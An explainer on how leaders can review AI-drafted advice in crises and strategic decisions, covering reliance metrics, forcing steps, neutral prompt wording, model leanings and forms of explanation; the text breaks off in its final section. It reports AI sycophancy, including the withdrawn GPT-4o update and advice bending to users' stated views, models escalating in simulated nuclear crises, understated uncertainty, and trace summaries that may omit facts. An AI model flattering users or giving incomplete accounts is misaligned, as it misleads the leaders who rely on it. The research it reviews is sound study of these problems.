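# Explanations and scenarios as aids for reviewing AI advice in crises and strategic decisions

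## AI advice to leaders and what counts as a good review

Leaders have long based decisions on material that other people prepare. A planning staff gives a general possible courses of action, a strategy department writes papers for the chief executive, and the head of an emergency agency works from situation reports. Software now drafts a growing share of this material. Much of it comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some of it recommends a specific option. The leader remains accountable for the choice, so somebody has to review the draft and decide whether to follow it. Explanations, which offer reasons for the advice, and scenarios, which describe ways the situation could develop, are meant to help with this review.

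### What AI now gives to staffs and executives

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched a system named Agent Network. Its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. People still choose the targets. The announcement mentions only options, but officials said in MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the agents would also help recommend courses of action. The difference is large for a reviewer, because a commander who receives a list of options has to compare them, while a *recommendation*, the option an AI system puts forward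 as the one to choose, comes with the comparison already made, and the commander has to reconstruct it to check it.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes how AI advice shifts the job of the officers around a commander from building an analysis to questioning one. Officers who are handed a polished plan, rather than building it themselves, don't know which parts are guesses, and weak assumptions get harder to spot as the output becomes more coherent.

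Elsewhere in government, an AI tool may provide only a summary. The US Energy Department uses a tool from the company Dataminr to report incidents around its nuclear security sites, according to the department's inventory of AI uses, cited in FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026). As described there, the tool makes no recommendations, but it can still shape a decision because the person on duty may never hear about an incident it leaves out.

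The evidence from companies is less clear. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), a survey from the research arm of a consultancy, asked top executives about AI in their strategic decisions. One in six used it actively, according to Business Chief's *How is AI helping CEOs Build Long-Term Strategic Growth?*, and 41% of chief executives told Capgemini Research Institute that they were experimenting with it. A board chair in Finland used ChatGPT during meetings to test assumptions, and a chair in Austria used a language model to help plan scenarios. The consultancy BCG lists similar uses, including stress-testing a strategy before people settle on their positions. George Westerman, an MIT lecturer who has trained the chief executives of several large companies, says in Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper*, "They are just using it as a substitute for a search engine."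 His remark deserves some weight, because "experimenting" could mean many things and Capgemini and BCG both sell advice on AI. A chatbot is also poorly suited to testing assumptions if it is strongly prone to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed.

### What sets these decisions apart

The Capgemini survey defines strategic decisions as choices that commit significant resources, carry significant risk and affect long-term performance, such as entering or leaving a market. A company makes such choices a handful of times in a generation. Crises are even rarer for any one leader, and they add time pressure. Markle Foundation's *New AIDE Report Charts a Path for Advancing Responsible Use of AI* (2026), which announces a study of AI in emergency management, describes responders who must process more information, coordinate with more agencies and act faster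 than before. Leaders may have weeks to review advice on a strategic choice but only minutes in a flood, so an aid that suits one can be useless in the other.

The people affected by these decisions also disagree about what to protect and what to give up, so even a perfect forecast would not settle what to do. In war, an opponent tries to make the advice wrong. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that decoy formations and spoofed signals could give a headquarters a false picture while its software runs as designed.

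Often the right answer never becomes known. If a company leaves a market, nobody can observe what would have happened had it stayed. In the experiments that supply most of the evidence on how people use AI advice, by contrast, researchers know the right answer to every item, and participants work through many items, so they can be scored by counting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments and found that 20 tested laypeople or crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks). The definitions below come from this research. They are clear and useful, but they assume that the right answer is known.

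### What an explanation is, and what it is for

An *explanation* is anything shown with a recommendation to help the reader see why the system made it or whether it is right. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city evacuate a coastal district before a storm. A *rationale* would be a few paragraphs arguing for evacuation. A *feature attribution* would show how much each input pushed the model towards or away from its recommendation. It might show that the forecast flood height counted strongly for evacuation and the narrow roads counted somewhat against it. A *contrastive explanation* would explain why the system preferred evacuation to one specific alternative, such as moving residents to upper floors. A *counterfactual* would state what would have to be different for the recommendation to change, perhaps a forecast flood height one metre lower.

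A *scenario* is a coherent description of how the situation could develop (the storm turns north, the bridge floods at midnight, the hospital loses power), and the mayor tests each option against it. She can vary one quantity at a time to look for a *switch point*, the value at which the best option changes. Switch points are easy to confuse with counterfactuals, which are facts about the system's output rather than claims about which option is really better. A badly built system's output can change at three metres when the sensible threshold is two.

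A request for an explanation can have any of three aims. The first is a better decision, meaning that the leader chooses well more often with the explanation than without it. The second is a justified decision, one the leader can defend with reasons that a board, a court or a parliament would accept. Leaders who work under *process accountability*, the duty to justify how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out, need such reasons even when things go well. The third is an auditable record, from which a stranger could later reconstruct what the system received, what it produced and what the leader changed. Such a record needs *provenance*, an account of where each fact came from, how old it is and what anyone did to it. Dia Adams, who chairs the board of a think tank called The AI Table, included transparent audit trails among the safeguards she called for when FedScoop asked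 her about AI in emergency services.

One document can sometimes serve all three aims, but the aims can conflict. A full log of inputs and outputs will satisfy an auditor but slow down a duty officer who has four minutes. A fluent rationale can make a bad decision easy to defend. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, which predates today's chatbots, reports a study in which 140 senior US executives all read that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology. Some, whom the article calls delegators, largely handed the decision over, and the article cautions that such executives may treat the recommendation as "a personal insurance policy" in case the investment fails. Executives who do this want a justification, so a persuasive explanation serves them whether or not the investment makes sense.

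The aims also require different levels of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the model's output. Suppose the system's explanation to the mayor includes the fact that the hospital's generators are in the basement. If she had overlooked this, learning it improves her decision even if it played no part in the model's computation. But if it played no part, an audit record that listed it as a reason for the system's recommendation would be false. Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on what it is for, and for most of what a leader has to do during a review, the main aim is a better decision.

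### The four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the leader follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Leader follows | Leader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Rejected good recommendation (*underreliance*) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Accepted error (*overreliance*) | Correct decision, error caught |

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A commander who distrusts a system, for example, may still follow it because nothing else is available in time. A survey showing that officers trust their software is therefore weak evidence that they rely on it appropriately.

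For a choice between two options the four cells yield a simple formula. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *F* the share of right recommendations that the leader follows, and *O* the share of wrong recommendations that the leader overrides. Then

final accuracy = *a*·*F* + (1 − *a*)·*O*

The first term counts the good advice that the leader accepted, and the second counts the bad advice that the leader rejected. The restriction to two options matters because rejecting the wrong one then leaves only the right one. A general with five courses of action can correctly reject the AI's choice and then pick another bad plan.

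In an invented example, 80 of 100 AI recommendations are right. Explanations raise the share of right recommendations that leaders follow from 90% to 95%, but lower the share of wrong ones they override from 40% to 30%.

| Out of 100 recommendations | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right and followed | 72 | 76 |
| Right but rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong and overridden | 8 | 6 |
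| Wrong but accepted | 12 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions** | **80** | **82** |

The explanations made these leaders more willing to follow advice of any kind. They now accept 95% of the right recommendations, up from 90%, and 70% of the wrong ones, up from 60%, so accepted errors have gone up from 12 to 14. Accuracy still rises by two points, but only because right recommendations are four times as common, and the explanations would therefore appear to work in a study that measured only accuracy.

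The explanations add two accepted errors and remove four rejections of good advice. If accepting an error does twice as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation, these effects cancel out. If it does more, the explanations make the overall result worse, despite the better score. At three times the harm, for example, the total harm equals that of 44 rejected good recommendations without explanations and 46 with them.

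In high-stakes work, whether it is worse to accept wrong AI advice or to reject correct advice depends on the decision. Accepting a proposal to attack a misidentified building is surely the more harmful error, but when a mayor rejects a correct proposal to evacuate, people die because of the rejection. A single accuracy figure hides these differences because it averages across decisions.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the point about accuracy with a starker pair of hypothetical explanations. In their example, an AI system is right 70% of the time, and people who can't tell its good advice from its bad follow half of it, which gives them 50% accuracy. With one type of explanation, they follow only 30 recommendations in 100, all of them correct. With the other, they follow 90, and the 10 they override are also correct. Both groups reach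 60% accuracy, but the first rejects 40 correct recommendations and accepts no errors, while the second accepts all 30 errors.

Two of their mathematical results suggest that keeping a human in charge is not a safeguard in itself, although many people believe it is. The first is that a reviewer who cannot distinguish right advice from wrong can never be expected to beat the AI working alone, however much of its advice she follows. The second is that if the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations is certain to do worse than the AI, because more than half of her overrides must reject good advice. As the AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct, but this does not justify approving its advice unchecked, since the remaining errors may be the ones that matter most.

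A review can go wrong in two ways, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a method for separating them. A leader may follow too much or too little advice overall, or may follow about the right amount but choose the wrong items. Learning the system's track record could help with the first problem. The second requires a way to check the case at hand, which most explanations are claimed to provide. In practice, aids often change how much advice people follow without improving their choice of which advice to follow. In an experiment that gave the AI different roles, *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that an AI playing devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, while an AI that simply recommended did the reverse. An AI that only supplied analysis reduced both, but only when the AI itself performed poorly.

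Suppose a commander already meant to destroy a bridge, the AI wrongly recommends destroying it, and he goes ahead. The four-cell table records an accepted error, although the advice may have changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore holds that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first judgement already agrees with the AI's advice. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had participants decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such independent first step, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. Both points seem right. But if a leader never wrote down an initial view, it is probably impossible to tell what the AI contributed.

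### Judging a decision when no answer is known

All of these quantities are proportions calculated over many decisions, so a minister who orders one evacuation has no *F* or *O*. Often nobody can tell which cell of the table her decision belongs in either. There are three substitutes for the answer key: the outcome, expert opinion, and the quality of the process.

Outcomes are what people care about, but luck makes them an unreliable way to judge a leader's decisions. If a leader's way of deciding succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of three unrelated major decisions fails is 49%. A leader who tosses a coin, and so succeeds half the time, has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three. With so few decisions, good decision-makers will regularly look bad, and an occasional poor one will look brilliant. Outcomes can also take years to arrive, and in a crisis they often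 don't show the benefit of acting. If a mayor evacuates a town and the sea wall holds, the evacuation looks like a waste, even though it may have been plainly correct given the forecast she had.

Expert rating avoids the wait. Specialists read the plan and score it, ideally without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. A planning trial at Nellis Air Force Base used this kind of rating to score plans for "viability", roughly whether they could work given limits such as fuel. But a workable plan can still be the wrong one. Experienced people also don't reliably agree. The 140 executives in the MIT Sloan study faced the same decision and the same recommendation, and depending on their style of deciding, some were prepared to invest up to 18% more than others. Raters who trained in the same schools as the planners will probably share their blind spots. Raters also judge mostly by plausibility,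 which language models are good at producing, so an expert reading a polished AI plan faces the same difficulty as the commander who has to review it.

The third measure is the process. The assessor asks whether the leader settled the criteria before seeing the recommendation, compared it with a real alternative, checked the facts that mattered most, heard an objection from someone free to make one, and knew what would have changed her mind. The assessor can examine all of this on the day, before luck affects the outcome, and it is all within the leader's control. This is the most practical of the three measures for rare decisions, and it is already the basis of process accountability.

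The weakness of a process measure is that people can complete its steps without thinking about the decision. AI makes this worse because a system that drafts the recommendation can also draft the list of rejected alternatives, the table of risks and the note of dissent within a minute, so a thick file is no longer evidence of thought. A process measure also assumes that its steps improve decisions, which has to be tested on cases where the answers are known. The results so far are mixed. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that the aid they tested improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made things worse, and six found no clear effect. The aids with no clear effect included showing people examples or the features that drove the output. A checklist that gives credit for including the system's explanation may therefore reward a step that has no effect.

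## What to settle before asking the AI

Some steps of a review only work if the leader takes them before the AI's answer appears. Once a mayor has read the AI's advice to evacuate the coastal district, she can't find out what she would have thought without it, and the wording of her request has already shaped the answer. So before asking, she has to decide whether to write down her own view and how to phrase the question. She also needs some idea of which way the model's advice tends to lean.

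### Writing down a view first

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one meets. People adjust from that answer but often stop too soon. In *First Impressions* (2026), people gave their opinion of products after reading an AI summary and user reviews. The summary swayed them more when they read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either order.

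Public bodies usually show officials the AI's assessment before they form their own judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it. They change it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it marks as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest that human review can consist mostly of approving the AI's assessment with little scrutiny. They don't prove that seeing the assessment first anchors officials' judgment, since the officials may be right to agree about the other prisoners.

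Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge mock defendants from witness statements, with an AI verdict that contradicted the statements in the last of three cases. People who judged before seeing the wrong verdict were more accurate than people who judged afterwards, which shows that a wrong verdict harms people's judgement. The study is weaker evidence about whether people keep a sound first judgement once the AI disagrees with it.

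Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to stop people acting on their first thought. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. It tested three cognitive forcing functions, or *forcing steps*, which make people think before they can accept a recommendation. The first made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, then let them revise it. The second delayed the AI's answer by 30 seconds, and the third showed it only on request.

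The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. For comparison, some meals came with the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and others came with no AI help.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
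|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Complexity rating (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

With a forcing step, people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's errors. But people without any AI did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong, so the forcing steps undid less than half of the harm. The overall score hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three meals in four, the totals imply that people using the AI did slightly worse on those meals with forcing steps than without them, at about 67% against 72%.

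The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer writing down a view to waiting 30 seconds. But writing leaves a record of what the leader thought before the AI contributed. A useful note can be very short: the option the leader favours, how sure she is, her main reason, and what fact would change her mind.

The evidence that users dislike forcing steps is mixed. Participants rated them as significantly more complex than advice shown at once. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes adding useful friction without making the tool tiresome as a central problem for designers. The problem is worse with executives than with paid participants, because executives can skip the step.

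In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how much longer people take when they must answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. In their main experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, some of them with timers running on the screen. Under time pressure, people who had to answer first took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for people who saw the recommendation immediately. Their overreliance rate was also lower (44% compared with 59%), while their accuracy was much the same (76% compared with 74%). Without timers, the order made little difference to time, overreliance or accuracy.

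These results may not apply to leaders. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group was less prone to automation bias. Trained officers may therefore need the step less than the online participants who supply most of the evidence.

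*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes the task closest to a leader's. In the study, 393 people acted as city councillors. A company had contaminated the water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of uneven quality and wrote an essay to justify accepting or refusing the offer. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, for the last third, throughout, or not at all. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust.

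| Access to the chatbot | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did clearly better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better, although the differences between individual groups were too small to rule out chance. Two other results with 30 minutes were firmer. People who worked alone and then consulted the chatbot wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it, with about as many arguments. People who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than people without it, which is a real disadvantage for a leader who will have to answer questions about the decision.

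Whether a leader can afford the step in a crisis depends on what the delay costs. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *r* the drop in the chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, *L* the loss from accepting it and *C* the cost of the delay. If the step doesn't also make her reject good advice, it pays when

*p* · *r* · *L* > *C*

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the drop is 15 points, as Swaroop and colleagues found under time pressure. Then *p* · *r* is 0.03, so the harm from the delay must be less than 3% of the harm from a wrong decision. An hour of private thought easily meets this condition when a company is considering whether to leave a market, but ten minutes probably doesn't when the only evacuation road will flood in twenty. The step also isn't worth the delay if the leader can't form any view from the raw material in the time she has, which may be what happened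 to the people who worked alone for most of their 10 minutes.

Even then she can spend ten seconds writing "evacuate, fairly sure". Better still, the city can decide in advance the flood height at which it will evacuate. In some emergencies, people decide before the AI's advice appears. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support on time-critical medical cases. In 31 of the 102 decisions for which the system had a wrong recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared, though a good recommendation would also have been useless that late.

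### Wording the request

A leader who has written down a view should keep it out of the request, mainly because the AI may be sycophantic. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. These ratings are impressions and don't measure how often the advice bent towards the user's view, and the donations didn't differ between the groups. But the ratings suggest that people can notice that a chatbot is sycophantic and still trust it.

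A leader who reveals her view before asking the AI learns less from its agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks her plan has a 50% chance of being right. A model that hasn't seen her opinion recommends the same plan 90% of the time when the plan is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, so its recommendation should raise her confidence to 69%. If she reveals her view first, the model agrees 95% of the time when the plan is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to 53%. The answer may read just as well in both cases, even though it is almost useless as a check in the second.

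Numbers in a request can do similar harm. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that figures in a prompt pull a model's estimate towards them, and that the usual remedies don't work well. A chief executive asking an AI what a factory is worth shouldn't mention that she has €40 million in mind.

Here is a leading request from a company that is thinking about its business in Poland:

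> We have lost money in Poland for three years and are planning to close the business there. Set out the case for closing it and the main risks we need to manage.

A neutral version would be:

> We are reviewing our business in Poland. The attached accounts cover the past ten years. The options are to continue as now, to keep only the two largest cities, to sell, or to close. For each, give the strongest case for it, the strongest case against it, and the facts that would make it the best choice. Add any option we have missed.

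In the leading version, the company reveals its preference, mentions only the bad years and asks for one side of the argument, so even a model with no tendency to flatter would return a one-sided paper.

The neutral version also doesn't ask for a recommendation, and some evidence supports leaving it out. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Their decisions showed no bias when they had no AI advice, or when a biased system only flagged information about the case. When the biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

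A leader could therefore ask for facts and options first, write down a view, and then ask for a recommendation. The drawback is that the recommendation being held back may be right. The results of *Beyond Recommender* suggest that holding it back makes most sense when the leader has reason to doubt the model on this kind of question.

### The leanings a model brings

Careful wording doesn't remove the tendencies a model has from its training. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked for these tendencies in simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn of the 21 games, both sides simultaneously chose a move from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored a return to the starting position as 0 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000, but the models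 saw only descriptions in words, not the scores.

GPT-5.2 changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest moves was 175, the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline the median was 900, above the threat of a strategic nuclear strike, and it won 75% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 typically climbed to about 850 in both kinds of game but never to all-out war. Gemini 3 Flash was the least predictable, and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. (GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the simulation's random accidents raised an already extreme move.)

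The list included eight moves that gave something up, starting with a minimal concession. No model ever used any of them, even when it was losing badly.

This is not a reliable forecast of how an AI adviser would behave, because the models played leaders rather than advising one, and their instructions gave the leaders temperaments. There were also only twenty-one games, and newer models have since appeared. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story. Still, two lessons for a staff seem reasonable. A model that looks cautious in an exercise without a time limit may not be cautious when there is one. And if a concession is a serious option, the staff should name it in the request, because the model may not propose it.

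Earlier models also gave different advice each time. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five of them a crisis modelled on the Taiwan Strait and asked each to recommend a course of action to the president in its own words. They collected 20 answers at a time and scored how far each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms produces a score of about 0.08, and they treated 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning had changed. All five models gave inconsistent answers by this standard, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

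Part of that variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. When Shrivastava and colleagues set it to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, most models' answers differed more than they had through chance alone. Those five models are now old. Payne's games didn't repeat the test, but they show that the framing of a crisis still mattered a great deal for models released more than a year later.

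In business, the best-documented AI biases concern forecasts. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week, in 1,283 contests. The model favoured stocks that had recently risen, but those stocks tended to fall back, so its rankings were often the reverse of what happened. It showed the same preference when Chen and colleagues relabelled the numbers as changes in cash flow, which suggests that a company's own accounts could trigger the same bias.

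GPT-4o was also too optimistic. It forecast an average return of 2.0% for the next month based on ten years of monthly returns averaging 1.38%, but the stocks returned 1.12%. Users may pick up this optimism, as executives seem to have done in one experiment when they consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price. Instructions to avoid bias didn't solve the problem. The most effective prompt change was to have the model first reflect on research into how investors extrapolate, and it reduced the extrapolation by only about 30%.

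Staff can look for such leanings by asking the same question many times with small changes. In the invented example below, the company asks about its Polish business in five ways, ten times each, and counts how often the model recommends closing it. The company starts a new session each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

| Wording | Runs out of 10 that recommend closing |
|---|---|
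| Neutral | 6 |
| Neutral, options in reverse order | 5 |
| "The board leans towards closing" | 9 |
| "The board leans towards staying" | 2 |
| "The board must decide by Friday" | 8 |

The runs with neutral wording split six to four, so a single run would not have shown how close the question is for this model. The gap between nine and two when the board's opinion changes is a strong sign of sycophancy. The deadline may also matter, but a difference between eight and six in ten runs could easily be chance, and the company would need more runs to tell.

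This test finds only leanings that change with the wording. A model that recommended closing in all 50 runs might still be extrapolating from three bad years. Asking a second developer's model may not help, because Chen and colleagues found similar extrapolation when they repeated their forecasts of the whole stock market with models from Anthropic and Google. A better comparison is with evidence from outside the models, such as how often businesses in a similar position have recovered.

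Staff can also misuse the test by running versions until one gives the answer the boss wants. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows how many versions are possible. It combined nine models with different framings, figures and ways of analysing the answers, which produced 2,430 versions of a single experiment on whether models show anchoring. Staff should therefore fix the wordings and the number of runs beforehand, and keep every answer. An emergency agency won't have time for 50 runs during a flood, so it would have to run the test during exercises, with the model it intends to use.

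### What developers ask of their models

Two developers publish detailed rules for how their models should behave, including when they give advice. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, models should express uncertainty where it matters and present contested questions from more than one side. The rules also prohibit sycophancy. A model may acknowledge the user's opinion but shouldn't change its own position just to agree, and the facts in its answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question. Nor should a model steer users to serve its own agenda.

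Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains much the same guidance. Claude should state claims with the confidence the evidence supports and volunteer information the user would want. It should speak up when a plan looks mistaken but respect the user's right to decide. It may persuade only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should protect people's ability to think for themselves. Under both documents, the AI should be balanced about alternatives, but it doesn't have to set out the rejected options with every recommendation.

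The rules describe what developers are aiming for, and models don't always comply. OpenAI's Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy in April 2025, when the company had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flattering and too quick to agree. GPT-4o also understated its uncertainty in the forecasts that Chen and colleagues collected, where ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time did so about 69% of the time. Both examples concern an older model, and the Claude model in Payne's games came out before the constitution, so none of this evidence shows how well current models follow current rules. A leader can check one of the rules by sending the same question twice with opposite opinions attached and comparing the facts in the two answers.

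## Reading the reasons the AI gives

A language model can produce good-sounding reasons for almost any recommendation, including a bad one, in a few seconds, so a leader learns little from the fact that it gave reasons. She learns more if the reasons contain something she can check, and what she can check depends a good deal on the form they take.

### One recommendation, four kinds of reason

The company reviewing its business in Poland has now asked for a recommendation, and the AI proposes closing the business. A forecasting model inside the system estimates a 30% chance that the business will return to profit within three years. The table shows four versions of the reasons the AI might give the chief executive. All the figures are invented.

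| Form | What the chief executive reads |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average for comparable businesses: 40%. Three years of losses: −17.5 points. Growing market: +7.5 points. Forecast: 30%. |
| Rationale | Closing is the soundest course. The business has lost money for three years, and larger rivals are taking most of the market's growth. Leaving now would free capital for stronger markets. |
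| Reasoning trace | Losses three years running. Market growing, so maybe wait? But the main leases end in March, and renewing means ten more years. Sell? No buyer in the papers. Waiting is expensive. Close. |
| Contrastive explanation | Closing ranks above selling because a sale would take about a year, and the business would lose another €6 million in that time. |

Feature attribution requires a model that turns a list of inputs into a number. A widely used method called SHAP in effect withholds inputs from the model and records how the number changes. Suppose the model forecasts 40% with no information about the business, 25% given only its losses, 50% given only its growing market, and 30% given both. Adding the losses first lowers the forecast by 15 points (from 40% to 25%). Adding them after the market lowers it by 20 (from 50% to 30%). SHAP assigns the losses the average, −17.5 points.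 The market gets the average of +10 and +5, which is +7.5, and the two contributions add up to the ten-point drop from 40% to 30%. With more inputs, SHAP averages over the many orders in which they could be added.

The chief executive can see from these numbers which inputs moved the forecast and in which direction. If she knows that one year's loss came from a single lawsuit, she has a specific reason to think 30% is too low. But the numbers describe how the model produced its forecast, not the situation in Poland, and they leave out anything the model never received, such as an offer for the business that arrived yesterday. Readers can also react to the wrong feature. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features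 relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate.

A language model writes a rationale the way it writes everything else, a word or part of a word at a time, following patterns in its training data. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues warn in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that readers should treat such text as a plausible narrative that fits the recommendation, since it gives no real insight into the model's workings. The chief executive can still check the rationale's factual claims, and will find the three years of losses in the accounts. Nothing could confirm the statement that closing is "the soundest course", because it only repeats the recommendation.

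Reasoning models are language models that also produce a reasoning trace, a long working text written before they answer. The trace can mention things that a tidy rationale omits. In the example, only the trace mentions the leases and the missing buyer, and the chief executive could check both in a few minutes. But she may never see those details. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace. The summary might leave out the line about the leases.

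A leader can get a contrastive explanation from a chatbot simply by naming an alternative and asking why the AI ranked it lower. A good answer narrows the argument to one difference, which she can check more easily than a whole case. If she wrote down her own view beforehand, that is the natural alternative to use. But almost any recommendation looks good beside a weak alternative, and a single sentence can't adequately compare two complicated plans.

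### Why reasons ought to help

The best argument for explanations is that they should reduce overreliance by making the AI's answers easier to check. People often accept an answer because checking it would take as much work as finding it themselves. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when the explanation made checking easier than working out the answer unaided. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* contrasts their work with an earlier experiment on reading comprehension, in which people tended to accept the AI's answer. They could check it by doing the task themselves or by working through the AI's summary and explanation, which was just as hard. Disappointing results of this kind may therefore mean only that the explanation didn't make checking easier.

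Suppose an AI tells an emergency planner that its evacuation plan can't use the harbour road because the bridge carries 40 buses an hour and the plan needs 60. She might have taken hours to find that problem herself, but she can check it with one phone call. If the AI told her instead that its plan "balances speed and safety", she would have to rebuild the plan to test the claim.

Most strategic recommendations mix claims that are easy to check, such as the end date of a lease, with claims that remain hard to check even with an explanation, such as whether a rival will keep growing for five years. According to the effort argument, a rationale should help with the first kind and do little for the second.

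The average results are discouraging. Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: AI help improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing to showing the AI's prediction alone. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at human-AI teams in general rather than explanations in particular. Their 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, although combinations did show gains in creating content.

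An average effect near zero can include tasks where explanations help and tasks where they harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions. Also, the 2022 meta-analysis concerned explanations built from features and rules, so it can't show how fluent prose from a language model affects decisions.

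### Rationales for real proposals

The experiment that comes closest to a strategic decision took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions, with up to $1 million in funding, for social enterprises. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real proposals from its 2024 challenge on health equity. The evaluators used a list of objective and subjective criteria to make 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should advance to the next round. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already recommended that each proposal pass or fail, and had named the criteria behind each failure.

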